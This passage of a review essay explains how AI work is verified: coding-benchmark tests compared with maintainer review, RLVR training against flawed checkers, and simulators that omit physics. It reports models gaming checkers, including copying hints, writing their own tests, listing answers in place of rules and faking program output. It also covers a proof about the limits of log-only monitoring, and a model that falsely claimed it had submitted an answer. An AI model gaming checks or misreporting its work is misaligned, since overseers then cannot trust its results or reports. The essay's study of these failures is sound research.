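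OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result, because its own models compete on SWE-Bench Pro and it released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same week. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, had already dropped the benchmark. The firm had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories instead of working them out.

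Both audits attribute the problem to how the tests were originally written. Programmers wrote them to protect a specific fix they already had from later changes. They had often discussed the problem at length with the maintainers, and much of what they agreed on was never written in the issue. The tests worked well for protecting that fix, but were a poor specification for judging other people's solutions.

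### What maintainers find in patches that pass

To learn how many faulty patches the tests accept, someone has to examine patches that passed. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports the largest such review by the projects' own maintainers. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and said whether they would merge each one or request changes. Most of the patches had passed the tests, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

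The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches as a baseline. These patches had all passed the tests, and the projects had merged them years before, but the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. Since the maintainers reject some good human work too, a raw acceptance rate understates the quality of an AI model's patches, so METR divides every rate by 0.68. A model whose patches the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%.

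Dividing in this way assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. Let q be the share of patches that deserve merging. If maintainers accept 68% of those and none of the bad ones, then 0.34 = 0.68q, and q is 50%. If they also accept 10% of the bad ones, then 0.34 = 0.68q + 0.10(1 − q), and q is 41%. The adjustment therefore overstates the AI models' performance if maintainers sometimes accept bad patches.

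Even with this adjustment, test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than maintainers' scores; without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass. If a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks but only 36% of its patches deserve merging, then 64 patches in every hundred don't deserve merging. Assuming the tests reject no good patches, 24 of those 64 pass, an accepted-error rate of about 38%. The highest rate for any checker in the first section's table was far lower, at 10%.

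How bad this is depends on why the maintainers objected, and METR asked them to choose a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't fix the problem or had bugs of their own, and others fixed the problem but broke other code. These are clear cases of accepted errors, because the software would not have worked. Many other patches worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches that failed to solve the problem. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker.

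The maintainers' verdicts are social feedback, but the maintainers still caught bugs that the tests missed, because someone who knows a project can think of untried inputs and other parts of the program that a change might affect. Maintainers come fairly close to meeting Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trusting an expert, at least on whether code works, because a bad merge tends to bring new bug reports. They get slower and vaguer feedback on whether code will be easy to maintain.

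Reviewers' opinions are also inconsistent. The projects had merged every human patch in the baseline, but METR's reviewers would have sent back about a third of them. On average they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being ready, so they mostly disagreed with the earlier reviewers about finishing touches. Taste may not explain all of the disagreement, because the issues were old, a project's standards can change, and METR's reviewers had to work without the automated checks they normally use.

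The gap between tests and maintainers also varied by project. METR found a gap of 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, the figures can't show whether pytest has weaker tests or a stricter maintainer. The study also didn't have two maintainers judge the same patch, so it didn't directly measure how much they disagree.

METR draws cautious conclusions about AI, partly because the models had one attempt at each task, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the patch. Better instructions might have fixed many of the complaints about style. However, the maintainers didn't require the AI patches to include tests, which made the review easier to pass. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the study covers one benchmark with one way of running the models. The gap seemed to be widening by about 10 points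 a year, but this trend largely disappeared when METR looked only at models that were the best available at release.

### Why the estimates of false rejections differ

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. To check this assumption, it showed maintainers 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue (3.7%) where a valid patch had failed the tests. This rate looks hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 59.4%.

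Most of the difference comes from how each group chose its cases. OpenAI looked at problems that o3 had repeatedly failed, where broken tests should be more common. METR took its 31 patches from a pilot and a later check, and chose them neither at random nor for difficulty. METR's sample is also so small that, even if it had been random, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

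OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers asked whether they would merge a particular patch that had failed the tests. If a wrong patch failed unfair tests, OpenAI would count a flawed task and METR would count a justified rejection. Reviewers who turn down a third of good human patches will probably also turn down some valid AI patches that failed the tests, which lowers METR's figure.

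So the 3.7% is weak evidence that false rejections are rare. This matters little for METR's main result, because the gap stayed about the same when METR adjusted for false rejections at that rate. It matters more for ranking models by their scores on the hardest tasks, where faulty tests may cause a large share of the remaining failures.

### Newer models and stricter graders

FrontierCode is the closest thing to a repeat of METR's study with 2026 models. It is a benchmark from Cognition, a company that sells an AI coding agent. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects and listed what a patch would need before they would merge it. A patch that fails any essential requirement scores zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 52% on the full set, 34% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13% on the hardest 50.

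The same model scored 69% on SWE-Bench Pro. The two benchmarks have different tasks, so its lower scores on FrontierCode don't measure how many of its passing SWE-Bench Pro patches were bad. But one FrontierCode task shows what a maintainer can object to in code that works. It asks for a single function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints all of a program's warnings. For warnings several lines long, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the other lines directly. The output is the same, so no test of the output could detect the difference. The maintainer's list forbids printing lines directly because if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING`, for example to send warnings to a file, the change would affect only the first line.

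FrontierCode is also designed to avoid the false rejections that OpenAI found. If a correct patch uses a different function name from the one in the tests, an AI model rewrites the tests to match before they run. Other AI models judge qualities such as readability. These models make errors of their own, and Cognition asked each task's author to look for them by trying to write a bad solution that passes and a good one that fails.

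Snorkel AI (2026) also runs a benchmark that grades quality as well as function. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored 34.7% on it, with 33 acceptable solutions. Of the 55 tasks that at least one of these models solved, all three solved only 13. Models with equal scores can therefore succeed on quite different problems.

### What a merge shows

Maintainers also make the opposite mistake and accept code that doesn't do what it's supposed to. *Merged, Not Measured* (September 2026) examined 30 patches that AI agents had written to make software faster and that maintainers had merged. Anyone can check whether such a patch works with a timer. Eighteen of the patches made the software clearly faster, and nine made no significant difference or made it slower.

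Many of the patches came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases the tests also passed on the old, unfixed code, so passing them couldn't show that the patch had worked. FrontierCode addresses this by running an AI's tests on the unfixed code and requiring them to fail. For claims about speed, a measurement that maintainers could repeat would be better evidence than their reading of the code or the author's description.

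A merge is even weaker evidence when no second person is involved. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) compared models in real work by studying the effect of a US export order that made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days in June 2026. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua followed 297 of these users and, for comparison, 8,908 developers who never used Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by only 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

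This could mean that the extra points on the benchmark have little practical value, or that people mostly give AI tasks the older model could already do. But a difference would be hard to detect from the merge rate, which was above 90% even before Fable 5 came out and had little room to improve. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers who wrote them did 95% of the merging, usually without anyone else's approval. Most of Hua's developers were therefore deciding that their own work was finished, whereas METR's maintainers were judging strangers' work for a shared project.

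### From code written to software used

Tests and maintainers judge a piece of code, but most people who pay for software want a program that someone will use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that write code while the developer watches, and agents that work alone. They matched each developer with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated combined effect of all three tools at each stage of making software.

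| What the study counted | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. The developers chose when to adopt the AI tools, so some of the increase might reflect a burst of enthusiasm for a new project. To test this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who bought a GitHub subscription without AI features. Their commits also jumped at first but soon fell back, whereas the increase among users of AI tools lasted for the 30 weeks of the study.

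Their explanation for the shrinking effect is that each stage needs human work as well as the output of the stage before. Someone has to review the code, fit it together and decide that it is ready. They fitted a simple model to the figures for the line-completing tools. In it, θ is the percentage by which a stage's output grows when its input from the previous stage grows by 1%, and σ measures how easily that input can replace human effort. With the best-fitting values, θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, unlimited free input could multiply the next stage's output by at most

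(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)) = 0.25^(−1/3) ≈ 1.6

if the human effort stays the same. The model is very simplified, as they acknowledge, but it suggests how much the time people need for reviewing can limit the value of faster code-writing.

The last stage they examined was use. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new entries also increased in Google's app store and the Chrome extension store. But the new apps as a group attracted no more use in their first three months than earlier groups, measured by downloads or, for Apple, by the number of ratings. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

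Demirer and colleagues can't tell from these figures whether the additional apps are worse or are just as good but lost among too many others, since people have limited time to look for new software. The figures also leave out programs that companies write for their own staff, which may be useful without ever appearing in a store. Of these checks, downloads come closest to measuring what a developer usually wants, but they are weak evidence of the code's quality, because an app can fail for lack of advertising and a badly written one can become popular.

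## Training a model against a faulty checker

A faulty test in a benchmark produces a wrong score, but training on that test changes the model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) treats every accepted answer as a success, so it can make wrong answers that the checker accepts more common, along with correct ones. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) worked out when these errors prevail over correct answers and tested the theory on a task with a deliberately poor checker.

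The task is to replace each of six digits with two digits, according to a table. If the table turns 1 into 21 and 2 into 12, the input 122112 becomes 21 12 12 21 21 12. An answer is correct only if all twelve digits are right, but the checker compares only the last two. Each prompt contains a hint, a twelve-digit answer with a mistake in the first ten digits but the last two correct. A model that copies the hint passes without doing the task, which is a simple case of reward hacking.

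Moya and colleagues first trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small model with about half a billion parameters, on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers with a wrong last digit. At that point the checker accepted 69.5% of the model's answers to test problems, and 30.5% of all its answers were correct. Twenty rounds of RLVR, with 16 answers in each, raised acceptance to 99.4% and cut correctness to 2.2%. Wrong answers that the checker accepted made up 97.2% of the total, so about 98% of accepted answers (97.2 / 99.4) were wrong. These figures are averages over five runs, all of which changed in the same direction.

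The checker's rule stayed the same throughout, but its accepted-error rate rose from 56% before RLVR (39.1 of every 69.5 wrong answers) to 99% afterwards (97.2 of every 97.8). The model's earlier training had included copied hints, so the experiment shows how RLVR spreads a shortcut that a model has already learned.

### Why reward can rise while correctness falls

Let p now be the share of answers that the checker accepts, p_G the share that are correct, and p_H the share that are wrong but accepted. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, p = p_G + p_H. Let q = p_H/p be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. An accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one 0, so the average reward is p. Replacing a correct answer with a wrong but accepted one leaves p unchanged, so the reward favors neither.

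Since p_G = p(1 − q), correctness changes at the rate

p_G′ = (1 − q)·p′ − p·q′

where a prime marks a rate of change. The first term is the gain from passing more often, and the second is the loss from a worse mix of accepted answers. Reward rises while correctness falls when the loss is larger:

p·q′ > (1 − q)·p′

Suppose p is 70% and q is 56%, roughly where the digit model started, and both rise by one percentage point. Higher acceptance adds about 0.44 points of correct answers, but the larger share of wrong answers among those accepted removes about 0.70, so correctness falls by about a quarter of a point.

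Two forces determine whether q grows, one of which Moya and colleagues call hack bias. Each update makes the model's accepted answers more likely, so when more of those answers are errors, more of the update reinforces errors. Hack bias never reduces q, and it tends to strengthen as q rises.

The other force, called correctness-to-hack leakage, arises because all answers depend on the same model parameters. A change that favours correct answers over rejected ones may favour accepted errors even more. Leakage can also work against accepted errors when the skill that separates correct answers from rejected ones also separates correct answers from accepted errors. The share q grows whenever the two forces add up to more than zero.

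Training can still improve a model when the checker accepts a few wrong answers. In a small simulation where Moya and colleagues could calculate every probability exactly, correctness kept rising when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start of training. It rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell from the beginning when half were wrong. These percentages are not general thresholds, because changing only the rejected answers changed whether and when correctness started to fall.

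### What a record of passes cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only the training logs can be guaranteed to detect when a checker accepts wrong answers, even if the logs include every prompt, answer and verdict and everything calculated from them. The proof compares two possible worlds with the same model, prompts, checker and random choices, and therefore the same logs. In one world every accepted answer is correct, and in the other some are wrong.

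1. The model starts out the same in both worlds, so it gives the same first answers.
2. The checker applies the same rule, so it returns the same verdicts.
3. The training program uses only those verdicts, so it makes the same update, and the next answers are the same too. This repeats until training ends.
4. The two records are therefore identical, and any monitor that reads only the record must reach the same conclusion in both worlds. An alarm is false in the first world, and silence misses the errors in the second.

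Longer logs don't help, because the argument applies at every step. Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't help either. Copied hints might be wrong and worked-out answers right, or the reverse might be true because whoever set the task wanted the hint copied. Any guess about a particular accepted answer is right in one case and wrong in the other. Likewise, an update that makes errors rarer in one case makes correct answers rarer in the other. The usual penalty for moving too far from the original model limits how much the mix of answers can change, but it can't ensure that the mix improves.

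We can rule out the world in which copying is right only because we understand the prompt, which says to replace the digits. The proof assumes no such understanding. The result therefore shows that a monitor can offer a guarantee only if it has some information about correctness beyond the checker's verdicts, not that every monitor fails.

### Audits of accepted answers

Audits provide that information. During training on the digit task, Moya and colleagues compared some accepted answers with the full twelve-digit solution. From the errors they found, they estimated which change to the model would make accepted errors more common. They took the opposite change, removed any part of it that would alter the acceptance rate, and applied the rest to the model. Because p = p_G + p_H, lowering p_H without changing p must raise p_G by the same amount.

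| Training | Accepted | Correct | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 69.5% | 30.5% | 56% |
| RLVR without audits | 99.4% | 2.2% | 98% |
| Every accepted answer audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 2% |
| Half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5% |
| A quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4% |

*Results on test problems, averaged over five runs for each kind of RLVR.*

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for all of them. Auditing half did slightly worse than auditing a quarter, probably by chance, since the runs varied by several points. The audits began when RLVR did, so these results show that audits can prevent the damage, but not that they can repair a model that is already damaged.

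The theory assumes that the checker stays fixed and never rejects a correct answer, and that the audits are accurate and cover all the accepted errors. If the checker rejects some correct answers, a fall in accepted errors no longer guarantees a rise in correctness, because the model may stop giving those answers. If developers add tests partway through, p and q can change without any change in the model, which the equations don't allow for. Partial audits can still work, as the table shows, but rarer audits make the correction noisier. The impossibility result still holds when the checker rejects correct answers, since false rejections only add to the number of worlds that fit the record.

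Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested audits on programming problems. Their four-billion-parameter model could pass by writing its own test function, which the grader then ran in place of the real tests. At the start, about a quarter of the model's answers were wrong answers that the grader accepted. They audited a third of the accepted answers with the real tests. When they picked these at random, accepted wrong answers rose to between 46% and 56% of all answers by the end, about the same as without audits (53%). When they started with the problems that had the fewest passing attempts, accepted wrong answers almost disappeared within about ten steps, with about half as many audits.

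The order matters because this kind of training compares 16 attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the average. If k of K attempts pass, each passing attempt is reinforced with a weight of √((K − 1)(K − k)/(Kk)). With 16 attempts, the weight is 3.75 if only one passes but 0.56 each if twelve pass. A wrong answer that the checker accepts is therefore reinforced most when few other attempts pass, so catching it in those cases removes the strongest reinforcement.

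The penalty for a detected error also mattered. Li and colleagues gave a pass 3.5 points and an ordinary failure 0.5. Auditing the eight problems with the fewest passes at each step left accepted errors at 46% when a detected error also scored 0.5, but eliminated them when it scored −2.5. If all the passing attempts at a problem are errors, scoring them as ordinary failures gives every attempt the same score, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The heavier penalty pushes the model away from those errors.

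Random audits probably worked in the digit task because Moya and colleagues gave each detected error more weight when they audited fewer answers. Li and colleagues found that random audits with similar weighting also brought accepted errors below 4%. In a second task, however, models trained with the weighting solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than models trained by auditing the problems with the fewest passes first. In both tasks the auditor was a reliable program that was practical to run on every answer. Li and colleagues did not test an unreliable auditor, and they warn that training would push a model towards any errors its auditor misses.

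### Lists in place of rules

Moya and colleagues planted their shortcut, but Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found one that widely used models take without a hint. In their puzzles, some trains go east and others west, and the model must find a rule that explains each train's direction. If train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a suitable rule is that trains with a red car go east. Some models gave no rule and just listed that train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west. A checker that tests only whether each train gets the right direction accepts this list as well as the rule.

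To tell them apart, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and tested the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it uses the old names. Of 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano answered 368 with shortcuts of this kind, including 184 of the hardest 250. GPT-5 mini did so 83 times at its highest reasoning effort, and GPT-5 four times. Some lists were worded like rules, such as a GPT-5 answer in which a train goes east if it has any of several cars, each identified by name.

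GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, apparently all trained without RLVR, never used the shortcut. This doesn't by itself show that RLVR causes models to use the shortcut, because Helff and colleagues had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two open models trained with RLVR never used it either. So Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, changing only the checker. With the ordinary checker, scores on the ordinary and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The score on the ordinary puzzles then kept rising while the score on the renamed ones levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the copy rewarded on the renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero.

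Correctness stalled in this experiment, whereas in the digit task it collapsed. The renaming test also shows that developers can sometimes get the missing information without auditing individual answers. It relies on the fact that a correct rule can't depend on what the trains are called, which rules out the possibility that a list is correct. The test would miss a shortcut that didn't use names, and the experiment covered only one family of puzzles.

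### Random errors and exploitable ones

Other faulty checkers do less damage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger those errors.

A model can't learn to trigger a checker's random errors. If the checker accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects correct ones at rate b, a wrong answer gets an average reward of a and a correct one gets 1 − b. As long as the difference, 1 − a − b, is positive, training should still move the model towards correct answers, though more slowly. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a model still improved from 5% to 72% on a set of maths problems, compared with 76% when the rewards were accurate. When they reversed 50%, which makes the difference zero, the model learned nothing.

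Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested checker errors that a model can trigger. They trained models on sums with long decimals and altered the checker to accept any answer containing a particular word. Gupta and Joshi give the final scores as 85.6% with an accurate checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the model opened with the word and then mostly did the sum properly. With "python", it wrote imitation program code, which earned the reward, and made up the output instead of doing the arithmetic.

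A checker with a lower error rate can do more damage. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted answers slightly too high or too low with one that accepted errors in only one direction. The one-sided checker passed fewer wrong answers at first but led to worse results, apparently because it taught the model to err consistently in that direction. False rejections did less harm. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, another learned to confuse the language detector with repeated words, and both still improved at arithmetic.

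Using an accurate checker on every tenth step was enough to get a stalled model improving again. Preventing the collapse took one on every second step, and even then the model usually learned to do the sums but kept the habit that triggered the error.

Weak tests may also do little harm if the model doesn't learn to exploit them. In another study in the review, weak programming tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points without changing accuracy on new problems, and the accepted errors didn't spread over 800 training steps. So the share of bad patches that SWE-bench's tests accept isn't enough to predict how training against those tests would affect a model.

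But random errors can also do serious damage. One Llama model collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, even though correct answers still scored 0.4 higher on average than wrong ones. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* that random and exploitable errors did similar damage. They trained models to explain why a security policy had allowed or blocked a request. A program can calculate exactly which facts mattered in this task, and training with that program raised the true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871.

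Another checker rewarded explanations for including enough facts to settle the decision, however many irrelevant facts they also included. The model padded its explanations, and the checker's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The true score fell to a similar level, 0.678, with a checker that misread each of ten facts with a probability of 15%. That is a lot of noise, since the checker misreads at least one fact in about 80% of explanations.

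A checker that used an out-of-date copy of the policy did almost no harm, because it still usually ranked better explanations above worse ones. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend measuring, before training, how often a checker prefers the worse of two answers. They are less sure how much damage to expect, because the padding checker lowered the true score by 0.218 points in the original set-up but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten further runs with other software and models.

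Most of this evidence comes from the Qwen family of models, which appears in 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model. One Qwen maths model improved by 21 points on the same set of maths problems when its rewards were completely random, compared with 29 points when they were correct. Researchers disagree about why, but one possibility is that the model had already seen the problems. Results from this family may therefore overstate how much random error other models can tolerate.

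## Simulators that leave out some of the physics

Engineers can't test every design on real equipment, so they often use a simulator, a program that calculates how a physical system should behave. Persuasion can't change a simulator's output, but the simulator contains only the physics that someone put into it. An answer can therefore agree with the simulator and still be wrong about the world. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested whether AI agents notice when this happens, using the routine laboratory task of measuring how well a material conducts and stores heat.

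### A plate with a hidden joint

In each task an agent investigates a plate of unknown material. A heater warms the front, the back loses heat to the air, and thermometers record the temperature. The agent sees the data from one experiment and may design up to four more, choosing the heater's power, how long it runs and where the thermometers go. It also has a simulator of heat flow through a plate, and a tool that finds the property values that make the simulator best match the data. The agent then reports three properties: the conductivity (how easily heat flows), the heat capacity (how much heat the material stores) and the rate of heat loss to the air. For each, it gives a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value.

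One sample has a glued joint inside it, but the simulator assumes a single solid piece. The joint resists the flow of heat, and the simulator can only account for this by lowering the conductivity. Under steady heating, a plate of thickness L and conductivity k has a thermal resistance of L/k for each unit of area, and the joint adds some further resistance R. The fit then settles on a false conductivity k′ for which

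L/k′ = L/k + R

If the joint adds 14% to the plate's resistance, k′ comes out about 12% too low. The experiments heat the plate only for a limited time, which makes the real fit more complicated, but the error goes in the same direction. For this sample, the best fit looks near-perfect on a chart, but its conductivity is 12% too low. The small differences between the fitted curve and the readings are a sign that something is wrong, because they follow a pattern when they should be random and reach about 25 times the thermometers' noise.

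That clue shows that something is wrong but not what, which is the Duhem–Quine problem again. The simulator may lack some physics, or its steps of time and distance may be too coarse. In some of the tasks, the only fault is coarse steps, which an agent can fix by choosing finer ones.

The full test has 93 tasks that no model had seen. Nine models attempted each task three times, for a total of 2,511 runs. In 38 tasks, the simulator lacks a physical effect and the agent has no correct simulator to switch to. The missing effect is a joint, a conductivity that changes with temperature, radiation from the front face, or heat loss through the sides. About 30% of the 93 tasks are controls with nothing wrong, which expose any agent that distrusts every simulator.

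The "real" sample is also a simulation, with steps four times finer and the missing effect included. Weston and colleagues therefore know its true properties exactly, which nobody does for a physical sample. But every hidden fault comes from a short list they wrote. A plate in a real laboratory could have a fault nobody has thought of, or a badly attached thermometer.

### How to score a range

An agent could make sure of containing the truth by reporting enormous ranges, so the main score also charges for width. It uses logarithms to base 10, so that a value twice the truth and a value half the truth count as equally wrong:

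score = width of the range + 40 × distance by which it misses the truth

Lower scores are better. On a practice task with a true conductivity of 0.70, Claude Opus 5.5 reported a range of 0.80 to 1.75. The width is log(1.75/0.80) = 0.34 and the miss is log(0.80/0.70) = 0.058, so the score is 0.34 + 40 × 0.058 = 2.66. GPT-6 Astra reported 0.68 to 0.72, which contains the true value and scores 0.025. A much wider range of 0.35 to 1.40 also contains the true value and would have scored 0.60, still much better than Opus's score.

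Reporting an honest range is the best strategy because the penalty for a miss is 40 times its size. Raising the top of the range by a small amount d increases the penalty for width by d, but reduces the penalty for a miss by 40d if the truth lies higher still. This improves the expected score only while the chance of a higher truth is above 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The same applies at the bottom, so the best range leaves out 2.5% at each end and covers 95%.

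### Good predictions from wrong properties

When the simulator left out some of the physics, only two of the nine models gave ranges that contained the truth about as often as they should have.

| Model, at its default setting | Ranges containing the truth | Typical error of the best guess | Runs with a gentle experiment | Misfit of the final fit, as a multiple of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
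| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 0.2% | 50% | 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 0.2% | 70% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 17% | 8% | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 17% | 42% | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 19% | 7% | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 17% | 17% | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | 18% | 31% | 14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 20% | 3% | 30 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 17% | 28% | 21 |

*Results on the 38 tasks with missing physics. A gentle experiment uses at most half the heating power of the one supplied.*

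On the controls, every model's ranges contained the truth at least 88% of the time, so the weaker models could do the ordinary work. Opus could also choose between simulators. Its ranges always contained the truth when the right simulator was among the options, but only 30% of the time when every option was wrong. The 30% figure comes from just three tasks.

Each agent also had to predict the result of an experiment it couldn't run, with three times the permitted power and duration. In every run with missing physics, the current Claude models and Astra gave a range that contained the result. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku did so even though about half of the ranges they gave for the properties were wrong. A conductivity that is too low can make up for a missing joint in predictions of the same plate's temperature, but it causes problems when an engineer uses it to design something without the joint.

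A prediction can come true even when the explanation behind it is false. Training a model on how well its simulator fits the data, or on whether its predictions come true, would reward most of these wrong answers. The result is weaker evidence of forecasting skill, because a wide enough range contains almost any outcome.

### What the two successful models did

Unlike the others, Astra and Fable searched for conditions in which the faulty simulator was accurate enough to use. Vague answers don't explain their success, since Astra's typical range was less than half as wide as Opus's.

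In the practice task that Opus got wrong, the question was about the plate's conductivity at room temperature. The conductivity rose with temperature, but the simulator treated it as constant. Opus ran only experiments that heated the plate strongly and reported a compromise between their results. Astra added experiments with gentle heating, in which the plate stayed close to room temperature and its conductivity was nearly constant. Opus could have reached nearly the same answer as Astra from its own data, because extending a straight line through its two fits back to no heating gives 0.71.

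Astra used different experiments for other faults. Heat takes time to reach the sides of a plate, so Astra ran short experiments that ended before much could escape there. On one task with a joint, it put thermometers inside the plate and found an unusually large drop in temperature between a quarter and halfway through. It then calculated the conductivity from the material on either side. In 96% of runs, Astra based its final answer on a single set of data that the simulator fitted well, whereas Opus usually pooled data that the simulator couldn't fit.

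Naming the missing effect mattered less than working around it. When Opus correctly named the effect, its ranges contained the truth only 77% of the time, while Astra's did so 82% of the time when it didn't name the effect. Astra identified heat loss through the sides in only one of 33 runs, but its ranges on those tasks contained the truth 85% of the time. Two AI models judged whether an explanation named the effect. They agreed in 98% of cases, but nobody checked their judgements against a person's. These judgements don't count towards the main score.

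### Hints and longer reasoning

Asking models for wider ranges did little to correct their overconfidence. Weston and colleagues told Opus, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku that the fitting tool's ranges assumed a correct simulator, and asked them to widen those ranges to allow for the simulator's possible errors. The share of ranges containing the truth changed by no more than a percentage point for each model. A model that has misjudged the size of the simulator's error can't widen its range by the right amount, and Opus's best guess was typically off by about twice the distance from that guess to the edge of its range.

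A different hint described Astra's method, which is to find conditions in which the simulator is accurate, confirm that it fits, and use only those data. The models followed it, and their scores became 1.6 to 2.5 times better. But the share of correct ranges rose by at most 7 points, because the models narrowed their ranges as their guesses improved. The hint helped most when conductivity changed with temperature, and Opus went from 73% to 98% on those tasks. "Heat gently" is an easy instruction to follow. The hint helped little on tasks with joints, which require an argument about where the heat slows down. Weston and colleagues wrote the hint after seeing Astra's work on the same tasks, so they repeated the experiment on new tasks, with the outcome measure fixed in advance, and got similar results.

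More reasoning helped some models much more than hints did. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus's score was 23 times better, and 93% of its ranges contained the truth. It wrote about 76,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per run, up from 3,500. It improved mostly by getting better at deciding which of its data to trust, and it still rarely designed gentle experiments. Long reasoning alone was not enough, since Qwen3.8 already wrote about 70,000 tokens per run and was right 38% of the time. Sonnet 4.5, Gemma and Muse gained nothing measurable from their highest settings, although Sonnet 4.5 and Muse didn't reason for much longer at those settings.

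The highest setting also caused a new problem. In 33 of its 198 runs, Opus reached the limit on how much text it could process and never submitted an answer. In 16 of those runs, it falsely stated that it had submitted one, which is a reason to check the log of an agent's actions as well as its own report.

### From simulation to hardware

The test has no physical plate, so it can't show how much changes when an AI system's work moves from the computer to the physical world. Robotics researchers call the difference between what a simulator predicts and what the real system does the simulation-to-reality gap. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides it into four parts. Suppose a robot has learned in simulation to put a coffee pot on a stove. A real camera may show the pot differently (an observation gap), and the real gripper may not close exactly as commanded (an action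 gap). The pot may slip where the simulated one stayed put (a transition gap), or the simulator may have counted a result as a success when the robot's owner would not (a reward gap).

One common precaution is to vary the simulator's settings during training, such as friction or weight, so that a robot can't learn to rely on one exact value. In 2024 researchers had language models search for suitable ranges for these settings, as well as for the reward that trains the robot. Varying the settings helps with errors in the ones someone thought to vary, but it doesn't add missing physics. For example, varying conductivity doesn't add a glued joint that the simulator leaves out.

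In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) survey AI agents that write programs for robots, laboratories and factories, and ask what physical tests need that software tests usually already have. The first need is a definition of success. A software project often comes with tests, but an instruction to put a pot on the stove doesn't specify how close the pot must be to the centre of the burner. In one analysis of failed attempts on simulated robots, about a quarter involved a success condition that the instruction omitted or contradicted. OpenAI found the same fault in SWE-bench's tests.

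Physical results also vary from one attempt to the next, so one success shows only that the program can work. If attempts are independent, ten successes in a row show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 26%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300. Every attempt uses robot time, and a person or machine has to put the objects back afterwards. A convenient reset can also hide failures if it never returns the robot to the awkward positions where it gets stuck.

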